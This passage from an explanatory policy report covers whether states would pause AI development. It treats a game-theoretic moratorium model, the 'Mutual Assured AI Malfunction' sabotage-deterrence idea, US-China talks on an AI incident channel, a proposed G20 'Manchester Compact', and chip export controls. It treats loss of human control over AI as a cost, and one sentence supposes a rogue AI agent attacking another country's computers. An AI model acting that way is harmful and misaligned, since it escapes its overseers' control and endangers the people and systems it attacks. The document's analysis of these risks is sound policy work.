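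They believed the plan would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but warned that the political will was missing and that advances in AI would weaken the plan. AI has advanced a great deal since then. No treaty can recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and as such models become better at research, a small group could use them to look for better algorithms without a large training run. A halt is also a much bigger sacrifice than the pacing in the running example. A government that thinks the danger is modest might value a decades-long halt at less than the 3 units it expects from racing, and would then have no reason to sign.

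### When self-interest leads to a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues published a model in May 2026 of when two states would choose a moratorium without anyone forcing them. Their choice depends on C, the harm from losing control, measured as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

Three other conditions matter: how far ahead the leader is, how much of the prize the loser misses, and how uncertain the technology is. The next table applies the paper's formulas to five cases. In the last two cases, the leader's chance of winning assumes that both states make the same choice.

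| Case | Only racing is stable if C is below | Only a mutual pause is stable if C is above | What happens in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even match, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
| Even match, loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 | Both race or both pause |
| Even match, more technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 | Both race or both pause |
| Leader has an 80% chance of winning | 2.9 | 3.1 | Leader pauses, follower races |
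| Leader has a 90% chance of winning | 1.0 | 3.7 | Leader pauses, follower races |

In the first three cases, the states have a coordination problem across a wide range of costs. A loser that keeps part of the prize has less to fear from pausing, which is a reason to share the gains. More uncertainty about the technology also helps, because it makes a state less confident that it would win by sprinting.

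When one country is clearly ahead, the country behind is the holdout. A leader with a 90% chance of winning pauses once it thinks losing control would be about as bad as winning would be good, but the follower keeps racing until C reaches 3.7. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. A designer would have to concentrate on changing the follower's incentives.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as costly. They point to warnings from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and new government safety institutes. But such a trend can reverse: they also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports. Roussel and colleagues say there is currently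 limited room for a moratorium. Their model has only two states, which each choose once, and they expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state could try to stop a holdout by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that the great powers can already do this. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to respond this way. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

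Such a threat deters only if carrying it out is better than giving in. Suppose one side races while the other holds back and will get 0 units if it does nothing. Sabotage has a 60% chance of stopping the racer and leaving both sides with 3 units, so the attacker's expected gain is 1.8 units. If sabotage also brings a 5% chance of a war in which each side loses 50 units, the attacker's expected loss is 2.5 units. The attack isn't worthwhile, and a racer that knows this can ignore the threat.

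The threat of sabotage becomes believable if losing the race is a disaster. If the other side expected to lose 20 units when its rival won, a 60% chance of preventing that would be worth 13.8 units. A lone racer certain to face sabotage would expect 2.5 units from racing and 6 from restraint, so it would hold back.

The same fear makes mistakes more likely. A state that gains 13.8 units by stopping a real bid for dominance, and loses 2.5 units whenever it attacks, should attack once it thinks the chance that a bid is real exceeds 18%. At that level of suspicion, about four out of five attacks would hit a project that wasn't a bid for dominance. The victim might then retaliate for what it considered an unprovoked attack.

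Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states reduce the danger by saying in advance what they would respond to and how, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals inspect projects. These steps would help, but they require the same communication and verification as a voluntary agreement. Sabotage is less useful against a project that progresses through better algorithms or is spread over many sites. The draft treaty's version of the threat is safer because its members would agree on the limits and look at evidence before acting, but an attack on a nuclear-armed holdout could still start a war.

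### What the United States, China and Britain have agreed or proposed

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they have not agreed to slow AI development. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on September 24 that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the channel during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week. The White House announced the same two steps. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.

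The dialogue is also meant to cover how each side tests advanced models before release and keeps humans in control, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow development. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

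The channel is mainly useful for preventing misunderstandings. If a rogue AI agent from one country attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation might stop the victim from treating the attack as an act of war. In the running example, the channel does not change the temptation or the exposure, and a state that was secretly racing would have no reason to report it.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention any limit on the pace of AI development. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions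 that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention that agreement.

Britain wants a broader arrangement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. None of these would limit the speed of AI development, but common rules on disclosure and independent checks could later help countries verify a limit. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the Compact could also bring other countries into an arrangement that has so far included only those two.

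### The dispute over export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which helps preserve the lead that would let American companies slow down. Suppose American developers have a three-month lead and move at half speed.

| Chinese developers' pace under export controls | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months |
| 75% | 12 months |
| 60% | 30 months |
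| 50% or less | Never |

Bessent thinks the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which attackers are using in cyberattacks. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules further. The new restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, if it has a licence.

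Critics worry that the controls will reduce trust. If China's leaders see the controls as an attempt to win the race, they may doubt that the United States would keep to a joint limit. In the running example, with an expected penalty of 2.5 units, a fall in trust from 60% to 40% would make both sides race. In *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test the fragile improvement in relations.

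The controls also give China more reason to make its own chips. Bessent reported that China had ordered few H200 chips as it tries to build its own supply, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. If China succeeded, the United States would lose its strongest threat against a holdout, and inspectors would have a second supply chain to track.

Whether the lead is worth the lost trust depends on what China would do if the controls were looser. If it would race anyway, relaxing them only shortens the lead. If it would accept a limit in return for chips, the United States wastes a valuable reward by keeping the controls whatever China does. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions encouraged countries to join because joining ended the restrictions. The American controls don't offer China a similar way to end them. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc,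 2026) reports that the two governments kept the controls out of the September talks on incident alerts.

The United States could test China's willingness with a small offer, such as remote access to better chips in a monitored data centre in return for inspections of large training runs.

A longer lead reduces the danger only if American developers use it to slow down. If they kept their full pace, the controls would help the United States win the race without making it any safer. In September, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
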